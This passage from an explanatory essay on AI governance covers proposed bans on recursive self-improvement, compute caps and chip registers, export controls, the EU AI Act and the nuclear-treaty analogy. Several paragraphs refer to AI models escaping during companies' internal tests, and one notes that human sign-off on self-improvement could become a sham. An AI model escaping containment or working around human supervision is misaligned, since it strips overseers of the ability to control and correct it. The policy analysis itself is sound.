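A freeze at the present level would not require a definition of superintelligence. But the judge would still have to decide which of two models is more capable, and a new model may be better at biology and worse at programming. The order would also bind only five companies, leaving their competitors abroad free to overtake them.

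Other plaintiffs have asked for less. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. This was temporary restraint by a leading developer. In October eight states asked for an order barring self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they share human values.

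### Forbidding AI that builds AI

Casar has also proposed a narrower law, which fits the prevention response better. The day after METR published its estimate, he called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He later described this "skinny bill" as a priority for the next Congress and said some Republicans might support it. Representative Ro Khanna plans a temporary ban. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* says it would apply to AI that improves itself and changes its objectives without human input, and would last until the government has written adequate rules.

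A ban on automated AI research would resemble Freitas's ban on foraging replicators, since it would prohibit only the process that could get out of control. But honest manufacturers would have lost almost nothing under Freitas's ban, while AI companies would have to give up one of the most valuable things they can have, their fastest way to improve their products. Each company would also suspect the others of continuing the research.

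It is also hard to say when the forbidden process begins. If the law covers only improvement "without human input", a company could evade it by having an engineer approve each step without reading it closely. If it covers any AI that greatly speeds up research, it forbids what METR found at Anthropic. According to Reason, the Sanders and Casar bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it.

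Khanna's proposal would provide some enforcement. Independent auditors would work inside every leading laboratory and report to a new federal agency, and developers who disabled safeguards could face criminal charges. Forrest suggested much the same in 1989. Auditors who see the daily work could notice if engineers were only pretending to supervise, but they would need a treaty to do this in a foreign laboratory.

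### Counting chips

The old argument about treaties has changed most. Drexler thought that AI had no equivalent of the rare isotopes that make nuclear technology easy to define, but it now has one in the large numbers of specialised chips that developers use to train the most capable models. The data centres that house these chips use as much power as a town, which makes them more conspicuous than anything in research on molecular manufacturing.

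Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed a treaty that would halt dangerous advances until development could proceed without catastrophic risk. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, drew on earlier work from the same institute to design what they call a "Compute Pause Button". It has three parts:

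- Hardware: chips that refuse to exceed a set number of calculations, that need a licence to keep working, or that connect only to a fixed group of other chips.
- Tracking: a worldwide register of chips, a record of each change of owner, and identity checks on buyers.
- Law: export controls, limits on production, and licences.

The licensed chip is similar to the nanofactory that Phoenix and Treder designed, which would make nothing without permission. But if somebody broke the lock on a nanofactory, it could make unlocked copies of itself, and they could make more. A chip cannot copy itself, so a cheat would have to unlock thousands of them. The lock on a chip can therefore be imperfect and still work. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that some of the hardware is not ready to use.

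The limits under discussion are 10^25 calculations for training a model and 10^20 calculations per second for a group of chips. If one chip performs 10^15 calculations per second, which is roughly right for recent chips, the second limit allows about 100,000 chips. The table shows how long groups of different sizes would take to train a model if they ran at full speed. Real training takes perhaps two or three times as long.

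| Chips | Time for 10^25 calculations | Time for 10^26 calculations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 12 days | 116 days |
| 1,000 | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 100 | 3.2 years | 32 years |

It is hard to hide 100,000 chips from satellites or the electricity company. A thousand would fit in an ordinary commercial building, but they would take years to train a model that required 10^26 calculations. If these figures are right, a ban would greatly slow anyone who broke it.

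Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that better methods steadily reduce the computing needed for a given ability, so any fixed limit on computing becomes outdated. If developers learned to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 calculations, a treaty that set its limit at that figure would not cover the model. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want experts to revise the limit whenever a model matches the previous best with less computing.

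*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 calculations to train today would take 216 times fewer in three years. The owner of the thousand hidden chips could then train it in a little over five days. Inspectors could lower the limit at the same pace, but they would soon have to watch groups of a hundred chips, which many universities and ordinary companies own. Reynolds's complaint about bureaucracy would then fully apply.

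This assumes that the methods keep improving during a ban. But researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a limit on chips would probably also slow the progress that makes the limit less effective. If efficiency only doubled each year, the hidden thousand would still need almost five months after three years. How long a treaty could last depends heavily on the rate of progress under a ban, which nobody has measured.

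Counting chips alone would not be enough, because people can see a data centre without knowing how its owners are using it. The owners can use the same chips to answer customers' questions and to train a new model. Altmann and Gubrud would have recognised this problem from general-purpose factories. Inspectors would need access to records or to the chips themselves, as well as aerial photographs.

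A cruder approach is to halt construction of new data centres. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would do this until Congress passed laws on AI's dangers. Almost anyone could check compliance. But developers could still train models in existing data centres, and better methods would let them do more with the same chips.

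### Staying ahead

President Donald Trump's policy is closest to the control response, although it is much less cautious than Drexler wanted. He told the United Nations in September 2026, "We will only encourage superintelligence," as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. He argues that restrictions would hand the lead to China. A week later he said that the technology companies would police each other because their businesses would suffer if anything went wrong. That is true of ordinary accidents, but a company that might become worth trillions of dollars by winning has less reason to hold back over a small risk of catastrophe when most of the harm would fall on other people.

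Two Senate bills would protect the American lead in AI from foreign competitors. LegiScan's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) lists a bipartisan bill from April that would restrict exports of advanced technology to "covered high-risk actors". PolicySoup's *S. 5252 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026) lists a bill from August that aims to stop foreign adversaries from extracting the main technical features of private American models. The August bill's sponsors evidently share Casar's belief that China learns from American systems, but they draw a different conclusion. Both bills were sent to committee.

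Export controls suit AI better than they would have suited assemblers, because hardly anyone can build an advanced chip, whereas scientists often build their own scanning microscopes. The controls have less effect on finished models. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone can then copy the weights and run the model. The best of these open-weight models come from China and are some months behind the leading private ones.

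A leading group may have less than a year between reaching a dangerous ability and seeing it on the internet. Drexler wanted the leader to use its time to build active shields before anyone else had assemblers. A few months may be enough to repair known software faults, but vaccines and new institutions take longer. Joy's remark that knowledge alone would enable mass destruction fits an open-weight model better than an assembler, because someone who downloads the model needs no laboratory to run it and nobody can recall it.

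Secrecy might lengthen the lead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history, several of which discuss this point. The philosopher Toby Ord noted that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He argued that even security of that standard would leave a leading AI team only slightly ahead of its rivals, so it would be a mistake to postpone safety work until just before the breakthrough. Zaidi and Dafoe warned that secrecy also damages deliberation inside a government and trust outside it.

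Rivals might also attack the leader. Hendrycks and colleagues, whom Hatz reviews, proposed that states should deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the necessary infrastructure. Data centres make this easier because saboteurs, like inspectors, can find them. The threat would work best before a model had been trained, since destroying a data centre afterwards does little if its owner has a copy of the weights elsewhere.

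Drexler's claim that a lag of a single day could be fatal has not held for AI so far, since companies and countries have trailed the leader by months and recovered. The claim could become truer if AI takes over AI research. If progress doubles in speed, a rival six months behind has as much ground to make up as one who was a year behind before. That is still far slower than with assemblers, which might multiply a country's factories 400-fold in a day. New models also need chips, which people have to manufacture at the ordinary pace.

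### Regulators with powers

The European Union has gone furthest with broad governance. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. The largest fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Forrest wanted a regulator in place before the first assembler, whereas Europe got one after AI had reached more than a billion people, though before anyone had built a superintelligence.

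The escapes have raised doubts about how far these powers extend. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers the companies' internal tests. If they are right, the Act applies to models on the market but not to the testing during which the escapes happened. A regulator of assemblers with the same gap in its powers could inspect products made by nanofactories but not a laboratory testing a replicator.

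The Act also relies on companies wanting European customers, so it has real influence over Anthropic and OpenAI but almost none over a secret government programme.

American federal policy is still mostly voluntary. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mentions a June 2026 order that lets developers share new models with the government before release. Voluntary reporting on nanomaterials had produced very little, but AI companies have done better, disclosing several embarrassing escapes themselves. Still, OpenAI's later admission about the four other services suggests that outsiders should not assume a first disclosure is complete. MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* reports that Casar, speaking at a Politico summit, rejected relying only on auditors paid by the companies. He wanted a federal agency because he considered the risks comparable to those of nuclear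 technology.

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, so stricter bills have a better chance of passing than when their sponsors wrote them. Trump could still veto them, although Boston 25 News reports that he has become more open to guardrails.

### Is AI like the bomb?

Advocates of a treaty usually compare it with nuclear arms control. Sanders recalled that Ronald Reagan had negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev despite their differences, and thought the United States and China could do the same. The critics Hatz reviews doubt that the cases are similar enough. They point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies develop it, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is.

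Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, objected to global control more generally. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues around AI and Robotics* (2023), he argued that worldwide bans would be unworkable and that the power needed to enforce them could itself become a grave danger. He preferred continuing discussion between countries, professional norms and more limited measures. His argument is close to Drexler's view of universal policing. It is weaker against a treaty that inspects large data centres and leaves most people's computers alone. It would be stronger if better methods made a few dozen chips dangerous, because inspectors would then have to look almost everywhere.

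Hatz replies to critics that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it also shows what is unlikely to work. The Baruch Plan of 1946, for example, would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under the control of an international body. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could object to export controls on the same grounds, even when they come with an offer to negotiate, as in the Sanders and Casar bill.

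The comparison with nuclear weapons holds best for training. Advanced chips resemble enriched uranium in that few plants can make them and a dangerous project needs a lot of them. The comparison is weaker after training because a finished model, unlike a bomb, can be copied as a file. An agreement on AI would therefore have to stop dangerous models before they existed, whereas nuclear treaties have limited weapons that states already had.

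Boudreaux and colleagues also argue that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and each saw an advantage in limiting the spread of the weapons. They expect no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean. The United States and the Soviet Union took more than twenty years after Hiroshima to reach that point. If methods keep improving sixfold a year, counting chips may be useful for much less than twenty years.
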